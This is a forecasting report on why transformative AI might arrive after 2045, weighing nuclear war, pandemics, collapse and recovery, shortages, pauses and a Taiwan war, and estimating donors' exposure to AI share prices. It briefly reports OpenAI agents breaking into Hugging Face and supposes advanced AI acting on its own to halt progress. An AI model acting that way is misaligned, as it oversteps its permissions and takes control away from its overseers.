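| War | Direct deaths | People without food two years later |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
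| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States and its allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The models assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The second war uses more than the roughly 350 weapons India and Pakistan had in 2025. Scientists also dispute how many cities would burn fiercely enough to lift soot that high, and if fewer did, the famine would be much smaller. But even the smallest war cuts crop calories by 7% on average over five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. Taiwan and South Korea import most of their grain, so a war thousands of kilometres away could starve the countries that make most of the world's advanced chips and memory.

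The Black Death shows that a society can lose a large share of its people without losing its technology. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. The population took two centuries to recover, but A Happier World says the plague did little harm to Europe's economic and technological development. Each survivor had more land and tools, wages rose, and some historians think this later encouraged people to invent machines.

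Modern industry is easier to break than medieval farming because it relies on specialists. Suppose a factory depends on 20 people who each do something nobody else there can do, and a disease kills a quarter of the population at random. The chance that all 20 survive is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. If each has one trained deputy, the chance that someone survives to do every job rises to about 27%.

Luisa Rodriguez is more optimistic about basic services. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings, power lines and the climate unharmed. She expects some regions would still have food, water and electricity, since four billion people would survive.

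Most experts Rodriguez spoke to agreed. A minority, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, think that losing half the population or less could cause a complete collapse, because modern supply chains have so little slack. Rodriguez is probably right about water and power, but chip making needs far more. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion, which companies can only recoup by selling worldwide.

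### Recovering from a collapse of industry

Rodriguez thinks that even a collapse that killed 99.9% of people probably wouldn't end humanity. If the 8 million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000 and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent, but a long worldwide winter would make them less so. Survivors would also have what she calls a grace period of a year to a decade, when they could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm.

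How long survivors would take to rebuild is much less certain. In a second piece, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez assumes survivors have fallen back to hunting and gathering. Her best guess is that if history ran again, farming societies would take about 10,000 years to industrialise. She estimates that books, abandoned engines and remembered science would make survivors 3 to 90 times faster, so they would need roughly 100 to 3,700 years. If the first industrial revolution was a stroke of luck, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

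Rodriguez wrote this draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years. Some readers thought the draft was too pessimistic. One estimated that recovery would take about 200 years, half to reach something like ancient Athens and half to copy the machines left behind by the old world.

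Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), by Florian Jehn, gives a much longer estimate of about 5,000 years. He adds up the typical length of each stage: 2,000 years to settle into farming, 2,500 to build a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to industrialise. He notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it did so with technology that other countries had already developed, and he doesn't expect survivors of a global collapse to get that kind of help.

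Much of the difference between a delay of 200 years and one of 5,000 depends on whether survivors have somebody or something to copy. The famine models suggest that Australia and New Zealand would be among the best-fed countries after even the largest war. If one of them kept its universities and some working factories, the rest of the world might recover more like China, which could copy other countries as it industrialized, than like Britain, which industrialized first. But Australia and New Zealand would have to cope with millions of refugees and do without most of the goods they now import.

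Depleted fossil fuels might slow recovery too. Britain industrialised with coal that lay near the surface, and much of the world's easiest coal has gone. MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, but he makes an exception for a world that has used up its fossil fuels (MacAskill, 2022). *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a forum essay, argues more generally that each time civilisation develops, it uses up the easiest resources and makes the next recovery harder.

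In an essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell explains that mirrors focusing sunlight would struggle to reach the heat of a blast furnace, so industry would have to burn something. Charcoal would work, but making it takes a lot of forest. Ruined cities, however, would be full of refined metal. A shortage of coal is unlikely to be the main obstacle after a setback in the next twenty years, because known reserves would last more than a century at today's rate of use. It would matter more after a second collapse.

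Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, also thinks that extinction and permanent collapse are unlikely but possible. In a comment under A Happier World's script, he said the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A few military governments might rebuild industry quickly and then develop transformative AI with little care for anyone else.

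### How long AI would be delayed

Suppose a setback at the start of 2030 stops all growth in effective compute for some years. Growth then resumes either at the running example's normal pace of 7.5-fold a year or at the slow pace of 2.1-fold used for shortages. The arrival dates are illustrative:

| Years without growth | Normal pace afterwards | Slow pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | late 2035 | mid-2042 |
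| 5 | late 2038 | mid-2045 |
| 10 | late 2043 | mid-2050 |
| 30 | late 2063 | mid-2070 |

A halt has to last about 12 years to make AI late if growth then returns to normal, but only five and a half years if growth stays slow. A recovery like West Germany's would therefore come close to the cutoff, and the death of a large part of humanity would almost certainly make AI late. The bottom row is too optimistic because it assumes that the old chips still work. If a tenth of them failed each year, only about 4% would be left after 30 years, and engineers might have to relearn how to make more.

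Existing AI models could shorten the delay. Wherever there was electricity to run it, survivors could use a model trained on chemistry textbooks and repair manuals to learn the work of specialists who had died. Nobody could do this after earlier disasters, so historical recovery times may overestimate the delay.

### How likely these catastrophes are

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public on how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among the public.

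The specialists disagreed with one another even more than with the superforecasters. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. Specialists who gave high numbers cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and weakening arms control, while those who gave low numbers noted that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that leaders have strong reasons not to use one. The median specialist put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

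The historical record is not yet enough to settle the argument. Among 79 security experts in 2005, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was also the most likely outcome under their forecast.

Ten million deaths would be horrific but would not necessarily delay AI much. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about something closer to the third grade of setback, whether nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth. Williams and colleagues' *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports median probabilities by 2050 of 3.4% from 12 specialists and 1.8% from 88 superforecasters. Spread evenly over time, that is about 2.3% and 1.2% for the years 2027 to 2045. For an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, the tournament's medians were 3% and 0.8% by 2100, which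 comes to well under 1% by 2045.

### When AI causes the setback

The pathogen forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and AI may have raised the risk since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners with biological weapons. This does not show that the models would help. Models do very well on written questions about laboratory problems, but the few controlled trials with beginners doing real laboratory work tested models much older than today's.

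In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already reached it by the time the results came out. The specialists also thought that safeguards on models and screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

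At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic between 2027 and 2045 is about 25%. But most such pandemics would not delay AI. COVID-19 killed about 150 times as many people as the survey's threshold, and AI progress still sped up.

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war started by mistake. Williams and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters about an inadvertent launch, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires back. The median specialist put the chance of one by 2030 at 1.3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. Both groups said such a launch would triple the risk of a catastrophe. A warning system that relied on AI might make such a mistake more likely, or it might catch one that a tired officer would miss.

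If people blamed AI for a disaster, governments might ban further development, and the two delays would add up. In the running example, damage that stops growth for five years from 2030 would, by itself, move the arrival of transformative AI to late 2038. A ten-year treaty starting in 2030 that freezes compute and slows algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year would, by itself, move it to late 2041. If the treaty follows the damage, transformative AI arrives in late 2046, so the two delays together make it late, though neither would alone.

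### Why preparation has to come first

Some work is useful only if it is finished before the setback. If the yearly risk is constant from 2027 through 2045, a food programme ready by the start of 2032 covers about three-quarters of the total risk over that period, and one ready by the start of 2042 covers about a fifth. COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year because researchers had already spent three decades on mRNA before the pandemic.

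Agreements to keep trading grain would also need to exist beforehand, with stocks large enough for countries to honor them. In the famine models, everyone could have enough to eat even after the 500-weapon war if countries shared food equally, threw none away and stopped feeding crops to animals. Governments are unlikely to arrange that during a famine. India banned most wheat exports in May 2022 after only a heatwave and a jump in prices.

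Donors could also try to prevent a war, though how good that option looks depends on whose forecast they believe. The survey asked about a secure network for leaders of nuclear states to talk in a crisis. The median specialist thought that $500 million would raise the chance of building the network from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. If that risk is 5%, the money has a 1 in 800 chance of preventing at least 10 million deaths, which works out to about $40,000 a life. The superforecasters' medians give about $420,000 a life. Both estimates are crude because they multiply medians, and they count only the minimum toll of 10 million deaths.

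A severe setback would destroy much of what other projects had built. Clinics would lose their suppliers, and AI regulators might lose their staff and the industry they regulated. Trained people who survived would keep their skills, and health workers who can spot an outbreak early might stop a pandemic from becoming severe. Preparedness work is therefore relatively more valuable to a planner who expects a pandemic or nuclear war to delay transformative AI, although such a delay is unlikely.

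### The world after a severe but recoverable setback

If a war or pandemic killed a tenth of humanity and industry needed 10 to 30 years to recover, money would be scarce and sometimes useless. Governments would spend what they had on food, power and housing, and few countries would be rich enough to give aid on the scale that America did after 1945. Share prices would have collapsed and banks might be closed, so a foundation with grain and medicine stored locally could do more than one with a large endowment abroad.

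People would still have the AI models that existed before the disaster, but not enough working machines to run them. Hospitals and armies would compete for the surviving chips, and power cuts would interrupt whatever was running. A clinic would do best with a small model on a cheap, solar-charged device, and printed manuals for when the device broke.

Relations between the great powers would depend on what caused the delay. After a nuclear war, the surviving governments would still hate each other and have warheads left, though West Germany and Japan became allies of the United States within about ten years of surrendering. A pandemic might bring countries together, or it might lead them to close their borders and blame each other, especially if someone had made the pathogen. Countries that could still export food would gain influence, and they might have no AI industry.

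The danger from disease and war would be higher than on any other route. Hungry people catch infections more easily, refugees crowd together, and shortages give armies reasons to fight. The foundation's food and health projects would matter more than in any other world where transformative AI arrives late, if their stores and staff had survived.

Public trust in warnings about AI would rise if AI had helped cause the disaster, perhaps enough to keep a ban in place for a generation. Otherwise, people might think the experts had worried about the wrong thing. Even a correct warning doesn't always build trust. Scientists had warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, but Americans' confidence in scientists fell during COVID-19. Graduates of the training project would find little work on advanced AI while the chip factories were idle, but hospitals and power companies would need people who could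 keep old systems running safely.

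## Working out how likely each route is

A nuclear war could delay transformative AI by decades. A crash in AI shares would probably delay it by less than five years, but a crash is far more likely. To judge which late worlds deserve the most attention, a planner has to combine how likely each event is with how likely it would be to make AI late.

### The rule and an example

A route's contribution to late arrival is the chance that it happens, multiplied by the chance that it then delays transformative AI past the end of 2045. Its weight is its contribution divided by the sum of all routes' contributions. The table applies this rule for the foundation in the running example, using only illustrative figures.

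| Route | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then makes AI late | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 30% | 60% | 18% | 45% |
| Shortage | 50% | 14% | 7% | 17.5% |
| Crash | 60% | 5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Pause or compute cap | 20% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| War over Taiwan | 15% | 20% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Civilizational setback | 5% | 60% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Total | | | 40% | 100% |

The crash is the most likely of these events, but it has only 7.5% of the weight because AI investment would probably recover within a few years. A civilizational setback is one-twelfth as likely but has the same weight.

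A route's weight is the share of late worlds in which it is the reason for the delay. Many other late worlds go through the same event, but are late for a different reason. If the six routes are independent, about 62% of late worlds have had a crash at some point, and about 20% have had a war over Taiwan. A planner picturing a late world should therefore usually include a crash in its history, even though the crash is seldom why AI is late.

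### Turning years of delay into a chance of being late

A four-year delay makes AI late only if it was otherwise due between 2042 and 2045. The chance of that depends on how much of a forecast's probability falls in those years. The next table uses a lognormal curve fitted to Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038 and a very long tail.

| Length of delay | AI must otherwise have been due in | Chance |
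|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2044–45 | 3% |
| 4 years | 2042–45 | 6% |
| 8 years | 2038–45 | 15% |
| 13 years | 2033–45 | 30% |
| 20 years or more | Any year up to 2045 | 64% |

No delay can score higher than 64%, because on this curve AI is late anyway in the other 36% of futures.

Most of the foundation's figures follow from these. A shortage that starts around 2030 delays AI by about eight years, which gives roughly 14%. A serious crash delays it by two to four years, or occasionally eight, so 5% is reasonable. The 30% for a pause assumes a delay of about 13 years, which would take a treaty that freezes compute, slows research and lasts about 16 years. The 60% for a setback is close to the maximum and probably a little high, since some setbacks would ruin only one major economy.

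A war over Taiwan would delay AI by about three years if chip making and investment recovered quickly, and by 12 to 14 years if they recovered slowly. The chance of transformative AI arriving late is about 5% with the shorter delay and 30% with the longer one. If investors are no more likely to abandon AI after a war than at other times, which is 60% in this example, the weighted average is 20%.

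The plateau's 60% is about the midpoint of the 46% to 75% that the record of older technology forecasts implies for a stall that begins in 2030 and lasts past 2045. The Alignment Forum post that gives a median of about 2075 for AGI suggests that 60% may be too low. According to the post, several important ideas may be missing, and many of them can only come one after another. At the faster of the two historical rates, the chance of still waiting at the end of 2045 is 46% if one idea is missing but 82% if two must come in a row. Using 82% in the foundation's table would raise the plateau's weight to 53%.

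Ord's dates already allow for wars and crashes, so using them as the dates when AI is "otherwise due" counts some of the delay twice. The error is small. If the median moves to 2033 and the spread stays the same, the chance of a late arrival falls to 5% for a four-year delay and 13% for an eight-year delay. The spread matters much more. Someone certain that AI was due in late 2033 would conclude that no delay shorter than 12 years could make it late.

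The chance of a plateau is harder to settle because opinion about it changes quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how early dates for AGI became popular around the start of 2025, fell out of favour later that year, and returned in early 2026. Someone filling in the foundation's table might have put the chance of a plateau at 45% when early dates were out of favour and 15% a few months later, which would have cut the plateau's weight from 55% to 29%.

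### What published estimates imply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same rule for some of the events that might stop AGI from arriving by 2043. They put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043 at 75%, which gives 30%. For an economic depression, they multiplied 10% by 50% to get 5%. They counted one depression in about 200 years that had slowed technology, that of the 1930s, when American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not recover until the 1960s. They put the chance of delay from pandemics at 10%, half from natural diseases and half from engineered ones. They also gave 30% for regulation and 10% for delay caused by AI itself, but they guessed these two figures directly, without estimating separate chances for the event and its effect.

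Their other factors cover the ground of plateaus and shortages, so the fair comparison is with the foundation's remaining four routes. The shares turn out to be fairly similar:

| Reason for delay | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | The foundation (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, a pause, or AI advising caution | 47% | 40% |
| War, pandemic or other setback | 47% | 40% |
| Depression or crash | 6% | 20% |

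But their figures imply a 62% chance that at least one of these events makes AI miss the deadline, against 14% for the foundation. The main reason is that they expected AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come in the last five years before then. If the due dates are spread evenly over those five years, a delay of just under four years pushes three-quarters of them past the deadline. They recommend much lower figures for anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years. A planner who believes AI is due around 2040 should move toward their higher figures. Using 75% instead of 20% for the war over Taiwan would raise its weight in the foundation's table from 7.5% to 23%.

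The 40% chance of war is based partly on a July 2021 forecast by six superforecasters, who gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 36% over 15 years. No such conflict occurred in those five years, but the superforecasters had thought that the likelier outcome, so it is only weak evidence that they overestimated the risk.

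Progress since 2023 has weakened the case for several of their other factors. The lowest was a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run. They assumed that it would need roughly as much computing as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000, and that chips would become at most about 100 times as efficient in 15 years. A review of earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, quoted in a comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's scoring of *AI 2027*, found that they had predicted spending and chip prices well, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, far faster than expected. At that rate, better algorithms alone would bring a hundredfold gain in efficiency in a little over four years. An AI able to do any job might still be expensive, but 16% now looks too low.

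They also gave only a 40% chance that AGI would learn tasks faster than people do, because many skills depend on slow feedback from the real world. Slow feedback has been much less of an obstacle in programming and mathematics, where thousands of copies of a model can practise at once on problems that a computer checks.

Their 46% probability that enough chips and power stations would be built depended partly on when investors would see that AI makes money. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that leading AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 was about twice what forecasters in one survey had predicted. This gave investors a reason to fund construction early, although the autumn 2026 crash has made some of them more cautious.

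Readers also objected to the structure of the estimate. One pointed out that a war or a slow method of learning makes AGI harder to build without making it impossible, so the estimate should add up the delays instead of treating them as a series of tests that AI must pass. Another noted that the paper allows for events that hold AI back but not for events that speed it up. Giving a 5% chance each to an international race, a research breakthrough by an expensive AGI and an investment boom would raise the paper's 0.4% to about 14%. The same reader admitted that 5% might be much too high if AI was decades behind schedule, as most of the paper's futures imply. One of the paper's two writers agreed that it was reasonable to include such events.

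The foundation's table has the same gap. If there is a 30% chance that AI speeds up AI research enough to cancel a shortage, the shortage's chance of making AI late should fall from 14% to about 10%, and its contribution from 7% to 5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate depends heavily on the deadline. When they extend it to 2100, their total chance of AGI rises from 0.4% to 41%. The chance they give of war preventing it falls from 30% to 10%, because the world would have decades to recover.

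The Alignment Forum post gives reasons for its long tail but no separate figures for them. AGI might be extremely hard to make, civilisation might collapse, and there is a "sliver" of a chance that countries agree for a long time not to build it. The post considers an AI winter less likely because language models should make a lot of money. These reasons fit a large weight on the plateau and a small one on the crash. They also suggest that 15% may be too high for a pause.

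### Overlaps and combinations

A single world with late-arriving transformative AI can fit several rows of the table. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the slowest progress its author could argue for, leaving out catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In this scenario, good training data becomes hard to find, AI remains poor at work without clear right answers, and investors pull back for a while. A planner could put this future under shortage, plateau or crash, and might count it three times.

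Adding up the contributions overstates the chance of a late arrival when routes overlap. The contributions of the foundation's six routes add up to 40%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes AI late is about 35%. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' five events, the contributions add up to 85%, but the chance of at least one is 62%.

When a future includes both a crash and a plateau, the planner can avoid counting it twice by asking whether AI would still have been late without each one. If AI would have been late without the crash but not without the plateau, the future counts under the plateau. If either alone would have been enough to delay AI, the planner can split the future's probability between them. If AI is late only because both happened, the pair needs its own row.

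Two short delays can together make AI late even when neither would alone. Suppose AI is due in 2040, and a crash would delay it by four years and a war by three. With either delay alone, AI still arrives before the cutoff, but one after the other they move it to 2047. On the curve fitted to Ord's forecast, the crash makes AI late in 6% of futures, the war in 5%, and the two together in 12%. Adding the separate figures gives 11%, which is close only because two errors nearly cancel. The sum double-counts futures where AI was due in 2043–45 and leaves out those where it was due in 2039–41.

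This works only for short delays that don't overlap in time. For long delays, double counting is the bigger problem. For example, adding the 60% for a plateau to the 60% for a setback would give a 120% chance of late arrival.

### When one event makes another more likely

Some pairs of events tend to happen together. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly cause a crash in AI shares. It would also raise the chance of nuclear use. Nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 thought an invasion would roughly double that chance. On that estimate, about a quarter of nuclear catastrophes would happen in futures with a Taiwan war, compared with 15% if the two were unrelated.

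To see how a link between war and a crash changes the weights, suppose 14 of every 15 wars over Taiwan bring a crash. The overall chance of a crash stays at 60%, of which 14 points come with a war and 46 without. If a war comes with a crash, recovery is slow and the chance of late arrival is 30%, but if it comes without one, recovery is quick and the chance is 5%. These figures are also illustrative.

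| Route | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then makes AI late | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 30% | 60% | 18% | 44.4% |
| Shortage | 50% | 14% | 7% | 17.3% |
| Crash without a war | 46% | 5% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Pause or compute cap | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14.8% |
| War and crash together | 14% | 30% | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| War without a crash | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Civilizational setback | 5% | 60% | 3% | 7.4% |

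The total hardly changes, at 40.6%, but the weight on worlds with a war rises from 7.5% to about 10.5%. In nearly all of those worlds, donors have lost money and trade has broken down at the same time. Using the first table, the foundation could treat these as separate problems and assume that a rich donor would be available to help after the war.

One event can also make another less likely. A long compute cap would rarely follow a war between the countries that had to enforce it. A plateau makes a crash more likely, because investors are paying for expected improvements in AI, and a pause less likely, because governments have less to fear. A planner who raises their estimate of the chance of a plateau should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a pause.

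The strength of the links between the causes of delay is disputed. A reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' paper argued that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were one chain of events, and that all the causes of delay belong in a single estimate. The reply was that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seem fairly independent, and that each figure assumed the other events had not happened. The reader's example supports a link between war and depression, but pandemics look more independent, since COVID-19 did not start a world war or a long depression.

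Another reader noted that a world able to build enough chips for AGI would probably have many factories outside Taiwan, so an invasion of Taiwan would do less damage in that world. One of the pair agreed that their estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are today. The foundation's 20% estimate has the same weakness, particularly for a war in the 2040s.

### Routes missing from the list

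The six routes are not the only possible reasons for a late arrival. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention several others:

- AI systems more capable than people might warn that further progress was too dangerous, or might act to stop it.
- People might decide that it is wrong to copy, delete and sell the labour of AI systems that seem to have interests of their own.
- A rival country might attack AI companies, physically or through their computers, without starting a wider war.

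A row for "something else" allows for these and for reasons nobody has thought of. Its size is a guess, but leaving it out would mean guessing zero. If it contributes 4.4 points, it gets 10% of the weight and the plateau's share falls from 45% to 40.5%.

Forecasts of the arrival date provide a check on the total. The foundation's 40% is slightly above the third or so implied by Ord's forecast, but far below the roughly 70% implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. A planner who trusts the panel has to assign about 30 more percentage points. Assigning them all to the plateau would raise its share of the total to 69%. Assigning them all to unlisted routes would leave the plateau with 26% and give 43% to reasons that nobody has described. The first choice is easier to defend, because the panel's definition of AGI is demanding, and a world with plenty of useful AI that fell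 short of it would look like a plateau.

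## Checking how far donors' money depends on AI share prices

A project that takes twenty years to produce results usually needs other funders to continue the first funder's work. Several of the largest potential funders hold AI shares, or expect gifts from people who do. If AI shares collapsed in 2028, those funders could lose much of their money while the foundation's projects still had nineteen years to run.

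Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has warned that many donors to AI safety have fortunes tied to AI companies, so a crash would cut their giving just as the public began to dismiss warnings about AI as alarmist. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a similar argument about outside scrutiny of AI companies, expecting a fall in AI shares to shrink the money for such work just as the need for it grows. Its example is Redwood Research, a grant-funded non-profit and one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood's grant came from a fund built mostly on Facebook wealth, though, so the warning applies more to the next wave of donors than to the present one.

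### What the funders own

That grant came from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which funds work on global health, AI safety and other problems. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including just over $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

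Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. It valued the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. They had already moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and they own no part of OpenAI. If the estimate used Anthropic's September 2025 share price of $14.10, the stake was worth about $2.9 billion at the November 2026 offer price of $83, or about an eighth of everything the couple and their foundation had.

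An eighth may be far too low, because Facebook's parent, Meta, is a large AI company. If Meta shares made up half of the couple's other assets and counted as AI shares, the couple's exposure would be about 56%. A 60% fall in AI shares would then cut their wealth by 34% instead of 7%. The half is an invented figure, used to illustrate how much the couple's exposure depends on which companies count as AI companies.

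Coefficient Giving's grants already follow asset values. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. It did so because it expects much more giving in future, from Good Ventures and others, and wants charities to grow in time to use it, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Much of that money depends on "extremely volatile assets", and Coefficient Giving warns that it may never arrive. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the amount as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to health and wellbeing. If each turned out to be half of what Coefficient Giving expects, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount.

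Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. For several years up to 2024, he promised to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, so his minimum was about $20 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2024. It is unclear how much of his wealth is now in AI shares, but even a small early holding could be worth more than the rest of his wealth. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, puts the 2021 price at 26 cents a share, so each million dollars invested then and kept was worth about $320 million at the offer price.

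The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is even less diversified. It owned about 26% of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025, and later share issues have diluted that stake. If it still owns a fifth, its shares would be worth $250 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that Hindustan Times reports for the latest financing. After a 60% fall they would be worth $100 billion, still a hundred times the $1 billion minimum that the foundation plans to spend in 2026. A crash therefore need not force it to cut grants for years, provided it can find buyers for its shares, which don't trade publicly.

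Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at about $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and it adds shares of its own to those that staff donate. The match is three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer ones. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports estimates of $23 billion for staff pledges and $53 billion for the match. If those estimates assume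 a price of about $95, as the one for the fund does, the promises change with the share price like this:

| Promise | At the $83 offer price | At the 25 November low of $73.85 | At about $120 on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | $100bn | $162bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71bn | $63bn | $102bn |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66bn | $59bn | $96bn |
| Total | $249bn | $222bn | $360bn |

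The total rose by $138 billion in nine days, about seventy times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in all of 2026. The Public Benefit Fund also gains shares if the price passes certain levels. At the next level, about $124.50, it would receive another 2% of the company, worth roughly $42 billion.

### When donors can sell Anthropic shares

Most of this money can't move yet because of lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a fixed time after a company goes public. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule in Anthropic's prospectus. The founders must keep most of their shares until just after the company's third-quarter results in 2027, or for 365 days if that comes sooner. They may transfer up to 29% about six months earlier.

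At the offer price, 80% of the founders' shares were worth $112 billion, so all of them were worth $140 billion. The early release covers up to $41 billion of those shares at that price, or up to $16 billion if the price fell 60% before the release.

Other staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that they must use trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before a plan takes effect. *Anthropic Aktie* lists releases of up to 303 million shares on 15 December and again on 5 January. The largest release, of about 3 billion shares, comes by 17 May 2027. Many staff also can't give away most of their shares before the spring, so a charity that hires in January because of these pledges is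 relying on money that donors can't yet send.

The sales could also push the price down. Only about 6% of the company's shares trade freely, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so each large sale moves the price more. Donors who all wait for the same release date would be competing for buyers.

### The collapse of FTX

Charities have already lost a major funder in this way. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It had committed about $160 million by the autumn. In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the 10th, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

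Some groups also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it instead, but it had less money too, because Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year for reasons that had little to do with cryptocurrency. It paused most new commitments in the affected fields and raised its standard for grants.

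Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, whereas a fall in Anthropic's shares would not normally let anyone reclaim a gift that a charity had already received. But unpaid pledges would be just as vulnerable, and a project that had spent money in expectation of them would have the same problem as the Future Fund's grantees. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, says in the Associated Press article published by KSL that effective altruists (people who try to give where it does the most good) have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. However, having five funders gives much less protection than it appears to if they all own AI shares.

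### Estimating a project's exposure

The foundation can check each project by listing the funders it relies on, estimating the percentage of each funder's assets held in AI companies, and calculating how much each would lose if AI share prices fell. A 60% fall is severe but plausible, since technology shares fell further after 2000. In that case, an endowment with 80% of its assets in AI shares would lose 48% of its value, and one with 20% would lose 12%.

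Suppose the AI safety training project costs $10 million a year and has three funders, each of which cuts its gifts in proportion to its losses.

| Funder | Yearly gift | AI share of assets | Loss | Gift after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation | $4m | 20% | 12% | $3.5m |
| Staff of AI companies | $4m | 80% | 48% | $2.1m |
| A university | $2m | 0% | 0% | $2.0m |
| Total | $10m | | | $7.6m |

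The project loses 24% of its budget. It would lose 45% if the AI staff stopped giving until their shares recovered, as people often do when they feel poorer.

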